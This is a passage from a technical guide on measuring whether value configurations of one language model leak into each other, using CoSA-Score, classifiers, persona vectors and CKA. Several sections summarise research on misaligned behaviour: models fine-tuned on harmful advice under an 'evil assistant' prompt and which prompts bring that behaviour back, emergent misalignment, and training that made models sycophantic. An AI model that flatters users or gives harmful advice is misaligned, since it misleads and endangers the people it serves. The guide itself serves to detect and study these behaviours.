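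The developer could allow no change in other values, the change that correlations among people would predict (the human standard), or whatever change the written specification permits. The table applies these three standards to F's fall on tradition and to T's rise on care, from 0.50 to 0.62. For the human standard, suppose a survey shows that tradition scores are 0.2 lower for each additional point of freedom, and care scores are 0.2 higher for each additional point of tradition. Suppose also that F's specification permits a fall of 0.10 on tradition and that T's, as before, permits a rise of 0.05 on care.

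| | F on tradition | T on care |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained if no change is allowed | −0.15 | +0.12 |
| Unexplained by human correlations | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Unexplained by the specification | −0.05 | +0.07 |

T has leaked substantially toward C by the first standard and hardly at all by the second. The choice also changes the goal-space figures. Moving F's target from (0.80, 0.30) to (0.80, 0.20) lowers its steering error from 0.158 to 0.071 and its side effect from 0.32 to 0.08, although F has not changed.

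Allowing no change requires no survey and leaves no room to explain a change away. It suits questions where the values don't conflict, like the one about planning a church wedding, but on other questions it would penalize F for working as intended. It is also the default in Pan and colleagues' correction, which aims for zero movement along any direction the developer has not asked for.

Human correlations are more realistic, but they describe differences between people rather than changes within one person. Even if people who prize freedom tend to care less about tradition, a person who comes to prize freedom more will not necessarily care less about tradition. The correlations also depend partly on how researchers process the answers. Some people rate everything as important, so researchers commonly subtract each person's average rating from their scores. Each person's adjusted scores then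 sum to zero, so a higher score on one value means lower scores on others. With ten otherwise unrelated values of equal spread, this adjustment produces an average correlation of −1/9.

A more serious objection is that a human standard would allow the failures that matter most. Chang and colleagues' models did worst when a request ran against the usual correlation. For advisers, a similar case would be a configuration that gives high priority to both freedom and tradition, like many religious people who want the state to leave their community alone. A model that can't combine the two would shift toward the typical pattern, and a standard based on that pattern would count the shift as normal.

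Models also combine values in ways that the circle alone would not suggest. Opposed values do not always cancel, since conformity dominated hedonism in *VALUEFLOW*, and the effects of two related values on each other can be unequal. In a check on 20 questions, Pan and colleagues found that a persona stressing social justice raised concern for future generations by 0.90 on a ten-point scale, while a persona stressing future generations raised social justice by only 0.05. A correlation is the same in both directions, so no table of human correlations could predict both figures.

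The specification should therefore be the deciding standard. A developer can use it to require a combination of values that is rare among people, and to treat each direction separately. Pan and colleagues similarly distinguish leakage caused by overlapping vectors, which they always remove, from movement between related values, which a user can request by giving both values some weight. However, the developer has to set an allowance for every pair of values, and nobody will have thought about most of those pairs. The developer can use Schwartz's circle to judge which allowances may need to differ from zero and in which direction, and to spot surprising results that need a closer look, such as an F that becomes more traditional.

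### When a good average hides confusion

A developer with many configurations will want a single score for how well the model follows them all. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example, the CoSA-Score, for safety rules that vary between customers. Each customer describes in the system prompt what the model may write. A game studio might permit bloody fights but not severed limbs, while a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions might forbid alcohol.

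A judge gives each reply $y_{ij}$ to prompt $j$ under configuration $i$ a helpfulness score $h_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, and a safety score $f_{ij}$ of 1 if it obeys that configuration's rules and −1 if it does not. For $N$ configurations,

$$\text{CoSA-Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} h_{ij}\,f_{ij}.$$

A helpful reply that obeys the rules adds to the score, a helpful reply that breaks them subtracts from it, and a refusal counts as zero. Dividing by the number of prompts keeps the score between −1 and 1.

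The judge checks each reply only against the rules of its own configuration. Suppose the studio has no rule about alcohol, but 40 of its 100 test prompts ask for a story set in a bar, and in all 40 stories the bar serves only juice. The publisher's rule against alcohol has leaked into the studio's variant, but every story is still helpful and permitted, so the studio scores 1.0. If 10 of the publisher's 100 stories mention wine and the rest are faultless, the publisher scores 0.8. The average of 0.9 suggests good control, even though the studio's variant has completely adopted the publisher's rule. Leakage from a strict configuration into a permissive one does not lower the score as long as the replies remain helpful.

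Pooling the answers of several configurations before comparing them with a target can hide even more. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses option A 80 per cent of the time and a second group of equal size chooses it 20 per cent of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still chooses A half the time overall, which matches the combined population. Swapping F and T could likewise leave a pooled figure unchanged.

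To find such confusion, the developer has to score each reply under every configuration's rules and choose prompts for which those rules require different replies. A scene set in a juice bar satisfies both the studio's and the publisher's rules, so it doesn't help detect confusion between them. A prompt that explicitly asks for a scene with wine would show whether the studio's variant still writes one.

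## Testing whether configurations can be told apart

Scores on freedom, tradition and care show only the differences that the developer thought to test for. A classifier can also pick up other differences. Given a mixed set of replies from F, T and C, it predicts which adviser wrote each one, using any difference it can detect. This makes the test sensitive but easy to misread, because the difference that best identifies an adviser may have nothing to do with values.

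The developer asks every variant the same questions, so that the topic of a reply does not reveal which variant wrote it, and collects several replies to each question. As with the test items, the developer keeps all replies to a question together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, if F recommends a pastry school in Lisbon in four of its five replies about the bakery, a classifier trained on three of them can recognise the fourth by the word "Lisbon".

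The result is a confusion matrix. Suppose the classifier sees 100 replies from each adviser to questions it has never met.

| Written by | Named as F | Named as T | Named as C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| T | 5 | 70 | 25 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 70 |

It is right 220 times out of 300 (73 per cent), compared with 33 per cent for guessing. More than half of its errors confuse T with C. As in any comparison between configurations of the same model, these errors do not show which adviser has moved away from the base model, and both may have stayed close to it. Adding the base model as a fourth source helps, because replies from a weak T are then labelled "base" rather than "C".

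The developer can estimate the accuracy expected by chance by shuffling the variants' labels within each question, retraining the classifier and repeating this many times. The developer can also train F twice from different random starting points and measure how often the classifier tells the two copies apart. If it succeeds 65 per cent of the time, 65 per cent accuracy between F and T is no evidence that their values differ.

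*Back in Style* (2026), which concerns simulated customers, uses a measure that needs no classifier. For each persona, it takes the average similarity among that persona's own conversations and subtracts their average similarity to other personas' conversations. If the result is zero or less, the measure cannot separate that persona from the others. The subtraction matters because all the conversations sound like customer service, so even those from different personas are very similar.

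### From accuracy to distance

For two variants, the best accuracy that any classifier could reach depends only on the total variation distance between them, taken here over everything they might write. Let $p_F(r)$ and $p_T(r)$ be the probabilities that F and T write reply $r$. If each adviser is equally likely to be the source, the best guess is always the one more likely to write that reply, so

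$$\text{best accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_r \max\{p_F(r),\,p_T(r)\} = \frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2}.$$

The second step holds because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them. Over all replies, the half-sums add up to 1 and the half-differences add up to TV.

Suppose the advisers can give only three answers to the bakery question. F recommends the job abroad 60 per cent of the time, the bakery 10 per cent and a trial year 30 per cent. T recommends them 10, 60 and 30 per cent of the time. The larger probabilities for each answer are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, which sum to 1.5, and half of that gives the best accuracy, 75 per cent. TV is half of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0, or 0.5, and the formula gives the same 75 per cent. TV rises from 0 at 50 per cent accuracy to 1 at 100 per cent.

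A real classifier may fall short of the best one, so its accuracy $a$ on new replies gives only a lower limit, $\mathrm{TV} \ge 2a - 1$. Accuracy above chance shows that the variants differ, but a classifier may also score near chance because it is too weak or had too few examples. This accuracy is for a single reply, and observers can do better with more replies. If an observer is right 75 per cent of the time on one reply, a majority vote over five independent replies is right about 90 per cent of the time. A week of use can therefore make it easy to distinguish advisers that are hard to tell apart from one message.

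With more than two variants, there is no single TV to recover, and raw accuracies are comparable only when the number of variants is the same. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) reports that a classifier based on word and letter frequencies distinguished among 43 personas with 32.6 per cent accuracy, 14 times the chance rate of 2.3 per cent. With five personas, the same accuracy would be only 1.6 times chance.

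### Eleven personas, four methods

Maiya and colleagues ran the fullest classifier test of configurations on a shared model, using the eleven personas described earlier. They induced each persona in four ways: with a system prompt, with a steering vector, with only the first stage of their training (imitating the teacher's replies), and with the full training, which adds text in which the model describes itself or converses with a copy of itself. Each version answered 500 prompts. They then fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model suited to classification, to identify the persona from a reply. They trained a separate classifier for each of the three base models because the same persona differed between models.

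Next they tried to suppress the personas by repeating all 500 prompts with each of eight added instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." and a request to answer like a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. If the classifier could still identify the persona, the instruction had not fully removed it.

They scored the classifier by *F1*, which combines precision and recall for each persona. Precision ($P$) is the share of replies the classifier attributed to a persona that came from that persona, and recall ($R$) is the share of the persona's replies that the classifier attributed to it. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$. For T in the table above, precision is 70/95 and recall is 70/100, so F1 is 0.72.

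With system prompts, the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering worked much better on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but did poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B. Fine-tuning had the highest average, and the full training scored higher than the first stage alone. In a two-turn version of the test, the original model wrote an ordinary first reply, the user asked for more, and the trained model continued. F1 was 0.79 on Llama, 0.66 on Qwen and 0.84 on Gemma with the first stage alone, and 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 with the full training.

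For plain chat with no such pressure, the best figures come from *character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a LessWrong forum post that reruns the classifier on ten of the personas. The fully trained models scored 0.94 (Llama), 0.86 (Qwen) and 0.91 (Gemma).

These scores are high for eleven classes, but they are weak evidence about values. Only three of the personas (flourishing, loving and misaligned) directly concern ethics, while others, such as sarcastic and poetic, are mostly ways of talking. The researchers also trained the classifier on replies to the same 500 prompts that they reused with the added instructions, so they held out no questions. The classifier had no class for the default assistant, so it had to pick one of the eleven personas even when a prompted model dropped its character. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a variant went back to the default or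 turned into another persona. Lambert (2025), a co-author, acknowledges in *Opening the black box of character training* that the method needs more work, though he considers it the best available.

The eight instructions also mostly target tone. Several are requests for a neutral style, which a good adviser should follow. If a user asks F to drop the pep talk, F should write more plainly and still put freedom first. A classifier that relied on the pep talk would then fail, even though F's values had not changed.

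High scores can also come from bad writing. Some of the steered replies were exaggerated and incoherent, including one on vaccines that ran on in capital letters, and a classifier would easily recognise text like that. An LLM judge rated the fully trained model's replies as more coherent than the steered model's in 78 to 94 per cent of comparisons, depending on the base model.

### Ideas instead of prose

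In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) used a test that depends much less on tone. They gave nine language models five long personality profiles and 100 open-ended prompts, ranging from jokes to the meaning of life. Each model repeatedly wrote a ranked list of 25 answers. Another model extracted the items, and software grouped those with similar meanings into concepts. The test therefore compared which ideas came up and how high they ranked.

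Within each model, the researchers held out each question in turn, averaged each persona's results over the other 99, and matched the results for the held-out question to the nearest average. The match was correct 32.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 30.9 to 33.7), compared with 20 per cent by chance. The signal was real but weak, with accuracy ranging from 26.0 per cent on GPT-4.1 to 39.8 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash.

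The model behind a list was far easier to identify than the persona. When Wigler and Tsfasman pooled all nine models, a similar classifier named the right model 87.7 per cent of the time and the right persona only 10.1 per cent. Chance does not seem able to explain a persona score below 20 per cent, which probably results from the strong model signal. The closest match to GPT-4.1 with one persona tends to be GPT-4.1 with another, so the classifier gets the model right and the persona wrong. With the persona labels shuffled inside each model, the persona score was even lower, at 2.4 per cent.

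F, T and C should all use the same release of the base model. If F ran on a newer release than T, a classifier could separate them almost perfectly from differences between the releases alone.

The studies that reported 32 per cent and F1 scores of about 0.9 differ in too many ways for the gap to show that most of what separates personas is style. One used fine-tuned characters, some of them flamboyant, and the other used personality profiles in the prompt. Only one held out whole questions. Still, the gap is a good reason to run both kinds of test on the same variants.

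### Separable advisers can leak

Suppose F ends every reply with "It's your life" and T ends every reply with "Remember where you come from", but both always recommend the trial year. A classifier given whole replies can tell the advisers apart with 100 per cent accuracy, so TV is 1. TV is 0 for the recommendations alone, because both advisers give the same moral advice.

Something close to this happens in practice. When a user asked where to buy steroids, Maiya and colleagues' caring, sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own voice. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found a similar pattern in moral judgements of everyday disputes. On a scale where 3 is neutral, GPT-4o without a persona averaged 2.86, leaning toward blaming the person who told the story. The personas differed in emphasis, with female ones giving more weight to care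 and male ones to authority, but every group of personas also averaged below 3.

An adviser that leaks may still be recognisable from its choices as well as its tone. In the leakage matrix, T favoured tradition on 80 per cent of the tradition items, F on 15 per cent and the base model on 30 per cent. Suppose F rose to 40 per cent, well above anything its specification allows. An observer who learned only whether a single reply favoured tradition could still tell T from F 70 per cent of the time, down from 82.5 per cent, and no reasonable threshold for separability would flag the change.

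Replies should be inseparable when the configurations call for the same advice. If the woman writes that she smells gas in the bakery, F, T and C should all tell her to get everyone out and call for help. On such questions, a classifier choosing between two advisers should be right 50 per cent of the time, and a higher score would mean that a configuration was affecting replies it shouldn't affect. If half the test questions are like this and the classifier reaches 90 per cent on the rest, its overall accuracy is only 70 per cent, although nothing is wrong. The developer should decide in advance which questions call for different advice under the specifications, and report accuracy separately for the two groups.

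### Taking away the easy clues

The developer can start by masking names and stock phrases, then retrain the classifier and check which words it now relies on, since it may have switched to another catchphrase. Wigler and Tsfasman applied a similar control to concepts, deleting those that closely resembled the wording of the personality profiles in case the models were just repeating their instructions. As they deleted more concepts, accuracy fell from 32.3 per cent to 31.8, 30.3 and finally 28.4 per cent, with 63 per cent of the concepts left. Repetition therefore explains only part of the signal.

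Masking does not remove tone. *Point of Order* (2025), a paper on simulated civic debate, shows how much a classifier can infer from style. Its classifiers are meant to detect whether a generated remark sounds like a particular speaker. Another model can remove style by rewriting every reply as a plain summary of the recommendation and the reasons for it. The rewriting model must not be told which adviser wrote the reply, and it may still drop a value that F only hinted at. Length needs a separate check. If a classifier given only the word count can separate F from T, the developer should compare replies of similar length. Truncating long replies is a poor substitute because the recommendation often comes at the end.

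A stricter control is to classify the variants by their choices alone, without the prose. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) has the same personas rate two possible actions in a moral dilemma on a five-point scale and, separately, introduce themselves at length. A persona's voice can help a classifier identify it from the introductions but not from the ratings. The advisers' choices are harder to use because "option A" means something different in every question. The developer has to code each choice by the value it favours before a classifier can generalise to new questions, which brings back the list of values that the classifier was supposed to do without. Because a classifier trained on full replies can use any difference between the variants, the developer needs the coded choices to check whether they favour different values.

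Even held-out questions may closely resemble the training questions. A harder test is to train the classifier on questions about family and test it on questions about money or work. The LessWrong post went further and changed the kind of text. It had the character-trained models carry out office tasks with software tools, then ran the classifier on the emails they wrote. F1 fell from 0.86–0.94 in chat to 0.29–0.55 on the emails, still well above chance (about 0.09).

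The personas may have weakened in the emails, as the post suggests, or they may have persisted in a form that a classifier trained on chat could not recognise. A reader of the post noted that a model might also suppress its character in any email, with or without the office tools. Training a second classifier on emails would help to distinguish between weakened and unrecognised personas. If it could identify the personas, they would still be separable, and the first classifier would have failed only because the features it learned from chat did not carry over to emails. If it could not, a developer whose advisers also write emails could not use the chat results as evidence that users were getting their chosen adviser in emails.

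## Using trait directions to detect one configuration in another

A classifier can show that T's replies differ from F's, but not whether T has picked up C's concern for other people. A *trait direction*, a direction in which the model's activations move when it expresses a trait, can give more specific evidence. A developer can detect leakage by measuring how far T's activations have moved along C's trait direction, without steering the model.

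### From contrasting prompts to a direction

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated method for finding a trait's direction from only the trait's name and description. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to ten personality traits. A language model first writes five pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, along with 40 questions that might bring the trait out and a rubric for a judge. The model under study then answers 20 of the questions under both kinds of prompt. As with a steering vector, the difference between the average activations of the two sets of replies gives the direction, or *persona vector*, written $v_C$ for care. The other 20 questions are for checking the result. None of the ten traits is a value configuration, but one comes close to T, because its prompts tell the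 model to prefer established methods to new ones, or the reverse.

Each layer yields its own direction, so the researcher has to choose a layer. Feng and colleagues added their vectors to Qwen2.5-7B at five layers and had a judge score the traits from 0 to 100. The average score was 50.5 at layer 5, 56.9 at layer 15, 71.4 at layer 20 and 56.7 at layer 25. Carelessness scored 84.4 at layer 20 and at most 17.5 at the other four. But the best layer for steering may not be the best for detection, so for a detector it makes more sense to choose the layer whose readings best separate caring from uncaring replies to the 20 held-out questions.

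Steering is still a useful check that the direction affects the trait at all. For care, subtracting the vector may be a better test than adding it. Qwen already scored 90.8 on compassion without steering, so adding the vector raised the score only to 95.9, while subtracting it lowered the score to 71.8.

To read a new reply $r$ of $n$ tokens, the developer *projects* its activations $h_t$ onto the direction and averages:

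$$p_C(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t \cdot \frac{v_C}{\lVert v_C\rVert}.$$

A higher value means that the activations lie further toward care. One can also take the reading at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Anthropic reports that the "evil" vector tended to be active there when the model was about to give an evil reply.

To measure the effect of fine-tuning, the developer gives the model the same prompts before and after training and subtracts the average projection before training from the average after. Chen and colleagues found that these shifts correlated strongly with changes in the expressed trait, both intended and unintended. A developer can also project the training data onto the direction to predict such changes before training. When Anthropic's researchers trained models on real conversations, the models trained on those that most activated the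 sycophancy (flattery) vector became the most sycophantic. High-scoring conversations still strengthened the trait after a language model had removed those that openly showed it. A developer could likewise project T's example replies onto C's direction before training T, to check whether the teacher model has a caring habit that nobody noticed.

### Differences between prompts and within one prompt

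A strong correlation between projections and expressed traits can be ambiguous when the replies come from very different prompts. Anthropic's monitoring experiment used system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used a similar design, with five system prompts at each of five levels of a trait, and found that projections rose roughly in line with the level.

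Suppose ten replies under an uncaring prompt have projections near 1 and judged care near 10, and ten replies under a caring prompt have projections near 5 and judged care near 90. Across all 20 replies, the correlation is almost perfect. Yet within each group, replies with higher projections may be no more caring than the rest. This result would show that the detector can distinguish C from its opposite, but not that it can identify the more caring of two replies from T or detect that T has become slightly more caring overall.

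The developer can test for this sensitivity by adding C's vector to a neutral model at low strengths, such as a tenth of the usual strength, and finding the lowest one that the detector picks up. A judge should score the same replies to show whether the added vector affected behaviour.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, predictions from the trait directions themselves reached a rank correlation of only 0.58 to 0.61 across 32 traits, which is a reason not to rely on directions alone. The audit recommends first trying to bring out a trait in behaviour, then using the directions as confirmation.

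### A detector for C in T

The detector needs prompts that give T no reason to sound like C, such as requests to plan a week of meals or explain a lease. T and a neutral control answer the same prompts, and the leakage score is the average difference between their projections onto C's direction.

For a small example, suppose each activation consists of only two numbers. Caring replies average (3, 5) and uncaring ones (0, 1), so C's direction is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by that gives (0.6, 0.8). On the neutral prompts, T's replies average (2.0, 2.5) and the control's average (1.8, 2.0). Their projections are

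$$p_T = 0.6 \times 2.0 + 0.8 \times 2.5 = 3.20, \qquad p_B = 0.6 \times 1.8 + 0.8 \times 2.0 = 2.68,$$

so T has moved 0.52 toward care. If C itself averages 4.68 on these prompts, it has moved 2.00, and T has gone about a quarter as far.

The developer needs a threshold to decide whether T's shift of 0.52 is more than chance. One way to set it is to make 19 additional neutral controls by the same process as T, each with different neutral material and a different random start. The developer measures their shifts in the same way and flags T only if its shift is larger than all 19 of theirs. If T has no more tendency toward care than the controls, each of the 20 models is equally likely to have the largest shift, so the false-positive rate is 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. If the controls' shifts range from −0.31 to 0.34, for example, the threshold is 0.34, and T's shift exceeds it.

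With ten controls, the false-positive rate would be 1 in 11, or 9 per cent. Twenty controls are easy to make if the advisers are system prompts, but take much more work if each one needs fine-tuning. The threshold would also cause the test to miss a real leak that moved T by 0.30. Three advisers require six comparisons, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26 per cent.

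A reading along a trait direction can also be compared with readings along random directions. When a model's average activations move by a distance $\ell$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, the projection of that movement onto a random direction has a typical size of $\ell/\sqrt{d}$. With 5,120 dimensions per layer, a movement of length 10 would typically produce a reading of about 0.14, so a reading of 0.52 is almost four times the typical size.

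Outperforming random directions is an easy test to pass, however. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted small sets of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one, separately for four subjects that included code and sport. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, 657 times as much as random sets would. But the sets for writing style overlapped more, by 0.801. Passing the test therefore shows that a direction reflects something the model represents consistently, which could be a tone of voice.

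Directions for unrelated traits, such as humour or formality, are a harder test. The developer extracts them in the same way and divides T's shift along each one by the shift of a variant made to show that trait. If T has shifted a quarter of the way toward both humour and care, the reading is probably not specific to care.

### When directions overlap

T's projection onto C's care direction can also rise because T is more traditional. Suppose T has moved 2.0 along its own direction, as intended, and the cosine similarity between that direction and C's is 0.26. The intended movement alone then adds 0.26 × 2.0 = 0.52 to T's projection onto C's direction, which accounts for all of T's apparent leakage. Cosine similarity is a poor predictor of behavioural side effects, but it determines exactly how much a movement along one direction changes the projection onto another at the same layer.

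Feng and colleagues measured how much such overlap affects behaviour. Their vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a cosine of 0.60, so when they steered the model toward nervousness, a detector would have registered 60 per cent as much movement along the carelessness direction as along the nervousness direction. At strength 2, steering raised the judged nervousness of replies by 83.8 points and their carelessness by 15.4, or 18 per cent as much. At strength 1, the increases were 32.6 and 7.7 points, or 24 per cent as much. Judge scores and activation distances are in different units, but the contrast suggests that a projection can make leakage look larger than it is in the replies.

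Other pairs interfered less. When the researchers held the outgoing-character vector constant and varied the compassion vector, agreeableness changed by 5.3 points per unit of strength and extraversion by 0.6.

Overlap also varies between models. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports average cosines between trait vectors of 0.078 on Gemma-3-27B, 0.090 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.146 on Qwen3.5-27B and 0.215 on Qwen3.5-9B. Averages like these can mislead because positive and negative cosines cancel. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025), the cosines between directions for five personality traits range from −0.554 to 0.682. They average only 0.01, but their average absolute value is 0.39. The developer therefore needs the cosine for each pair of directions.

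Bhandari and colleagues tried forcing all the directions to be at right angles. They report that this weakened steering substantially, though they give no figure. They think some traits depend on shared meaning, so removing it leaves a direction to which the model hardly responds. In the end they separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

Detection does not require steering, so the developer can leave the directions unchanged and subtract from T's reading on care the part that its movement toward tradition explains. In the example, this leaves nothing. But the subtraction can also remove real leakage. Looking after one's parents serves both tradition and care, so if T stresses it more than its specification allows, some of the excess may lie in the part that the directions share. The developer can tell whether this has happened only by checking T's answers to the care test items.

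### When the user causes the shift

A reading can also rise because of the person talking to the adviser. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* projected the activations of Gemma-2-27B-it onto the main directions of variation among many traits, in 2,940 conversations with simulated users who had contrasting styles, such as ironic and diplomatic. The model took on the user's style without being told to. The projections differed between contrasting styles by 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations, and the differences were statistically significant for 54 to 94 per cent of conversation topics. An LLM judge and simple measures of the text indicated that the replies had changed too.

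The method therefore detected a real change of manner that involved no second configuration. If T's customers write more warmly than F's, that alone could raise T's projections onto care above F's. A developer who takes readings from live conversations can't distinguish this effect from leakage without replaying the same user messages to T and to the control.

### Similarity to a whole state

A developer can also compare the whole list of activations instead of projecting onto one direction. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) used this approach to predict which system prompts would bring back a behaviour that training had suppressed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of harmful advice, and every example had a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant.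 This technique, inoculation prompting, is meant to tie the bad behaviour to the prompt so that the model rarely shows it otherwise.

The 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time on average with no system prompt, and 48.1 per cent of the time with the training prompt. Kwon and colleagues tried 18 system prompts, ranging from "You give bad advice" to "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless assistant", and collected 50 replies to each of eight questions. On separate questions, they recorded the activations at the last token before the reply and calculated their cosine similarity with the average activations from the training examples. A second experiment used 20 system prompts, and the suppressed habit was writing in capitals.

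The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of similarity and the rate at which the behaviour came back. The text comparison used a separate model to measure how close two prompts are in meaning.

| Behaviour and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of prompt text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
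| Capitals, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The activations were a better predictor than the text in every case. The advantage is clearest for capitals, where a request to sound like a town crier shares little wording with the training prompt. It is less certain for misalignment, because a single correlation of 0.77 over 18 prompts would have a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.91, which includes the 0.51 for text. The paper also uses the layer with the highest correlation, and it describes the prompts used to find that layer as held out but lists only one set for each behaviour.

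Kwon and colleagues point out that their results are correlational, so the similarity may accompany the behaviour without causing it. The results also cover only two behaviours and one family of models. Each data point is a system prompt, so the study does not show that similarity can identify which of several replies under the same prompt will be misaligned. For the advisers, the sensible use of similarity is to decide which candidate messages to test first. The developer could record T's activations after each message, compare them with C's typical activations, and start with the messages that bring the two closest together.

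### When the direction measures something else

A direction meant to measure care may instead track the topic of a conversation. In the mirroring study, when the simulated users had no assigned personality, topic accounted for 53 to 64 per cent of the variation in the trait readings. Giving T and the control the same questions removes much, but not all, of this effect, because T may bring up parents and grandparents when asked about meal planning. The direction may also track a warm tone.

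Nadaf's extraction method reduces the risk that a trait direction captures topic or style instead of the trait. The model reads the same reply twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as cautious. Because the words are identical, the reply's topic and tone can't account for the difference in activations. The resulting directions overlapped by 0.182 with those for style and by 0.097 with those for topic. Both overlaps are low, but 0.182 is more than 100 times the overlap expected from random directions, so the trait directions still capture some style.

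A behavioural test can settle whether topic or tone explains T's higher projection. The developer asks both T and the control to pick between fixed options, without writing any prose, such as covering a sick colleague's shift or keeping a free evening. If T picks the caring option no more often than the control, its higher projection probably came from its topic or tone. To find out which, the developer can tell the control to write warmly in one test and to mention family in another, and see which instruction raises its projection without changing its choices.

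The detector may also confuse discussing a value with holding it. T might write that the parents will be hurt if their daughter leaves, and then say that the deciding reason to stay is that the family has been bakers for four generations. The reply mentions care but doesn't base its advice on it. Nadaf's method helps here too, because both readings contain the same mentions of every value. But it contrasts two descriptions of the speaker, and a model can represent how a prompt describes it without acting accordingly.

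A question on which care and tradition call for different actions can test this. Suppose a grandmother is ill and frightened on the day of a religious festival that the family has always attended together, and her grandson asks whether to stay with her. If T advises him to stay more often than the control does, care has more influence on its decisions. If T writes at length about her fear but advises him to go to the festival as often as before, it has only discussed care more.

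The third possibility is that the direction no longer fits the model. A developer usually extracts C's direction from the base model, and training T may change how the model represents care. Some evidence suggests that directions last. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) stayed informative across checkpoints and later stages of training. Nadaf extracted directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning, then removed them from the activations throughout that training. Misaligned replies fell from 27.7 per cent to none, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference, so the old directions still mattered during training. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, and all the results come from one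 model.

If C's old direction no longer works in T, T's reading could be near zero even though T has leaked. The developer can check by adding the direction to T, then subtracting it, and having a judge score the care in the replies each time. If the scores rise and fall about as much as they did in the base model, the direction still works. If they barely change, the developer should extract a new direction from T itself, using the original prompts and questions, and repeat the measurement.

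## Comparing variants by their representations and weights

A trait direction can detect only a trait that someone thought to look for. To compare F and T as a whole, a developer can calculate one score for how similar their activations are across many prompts. If the advisers are adapters, the developer can also compare their weights, which requires no prompts. Both comparisons take little compute, but the evidence on whether they predict behaviour is mixed, and none of it concerns values.

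### What linear CKA measures

The usual score for activations is *linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA). The developer gives both variants the same prompts and records the activations at one layer, for example at the last token of each prompt. F's activations form a matrix $X$ with one row per prompt, and T's form a matrix $Y$. After subtracting the average of each column,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert},$$

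where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two variants arrange the prompts in the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

For a small example, suppose each activation consists of two numbers and every column already averages zero.

| Prompt | F | T |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a lease | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Plan a week of meals | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
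| Bakery or job abroad | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Church wedding | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

$X^{\top}X$ has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, $Y^{\top}Y$ has 8 and 2, and $Y^{\top}X$ has 4 and 2, with zeros elsewhere. CKA is therefore $(16+4)/(\sqrt{8}\times\sqrt{68})$, or 0.86. It is below 1 because the lease and the meal plan are twice as far apart in T as in F.

CKA ignores rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale. This lets it compare models whose activations differ in dimension, but it is a serious drawback when comparing variants of one model. Suppose the later layers produce advice favoring independence when the second number is positive. If T's second number changed sign on every prompt, its advice on the bakery and the wedding would be the opposite of F's, but CKA would still be 0.86.

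Subtracting the averages also removes any steering vector, because a steering vector adds the same numbers to the activations on every prompt. Two advisers that differ only in their steering vectors therefore have a CKA of exactly 1 at the layer where the developer adds the vectors, however different their advice. A reading along a trait direction depends on the shift in the average that CKA removes.

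CKA can also be high by chance when there are too few prompts. For two matrices of independent random numbers, it is roughly $p/(p+n)$, where $n$ is the number of prompts and $p$ is the number of activations per prompt. With 100 prompts and 4,096 activations, that is 0.98. The developer can find the chance level for real activations by shuffling T's rows and recalculating CKA.

### Near-identical scores, opposite advice

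CKA can be high even when two variants occasionally disagree about values. Suppose 1,000 prompts produce ten independent features of equal size, one of which records whether the model leans toward freedom or tradition. F and T match except on ten prompts about family duty, where this feature has the opposite sign. Nine features match perfectly and the tenth has a correlation of 0.98 between the variants, so CKA is $(9 + 0.98^2)/10$, or 0.996. Using only the ten family prompts would raise CKA to exactly 1, because the feature is reversed on all of them and CKA ignores reflections.

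CKA can also be low when two variants behave identically. Suppose F and T match on all ten features, but T has an eleventh that is five times as large, unrelated to the others and ignored by the later layers. Their replies are identical, but CKA falls to 0.13 because high-variance directions dominate the score.

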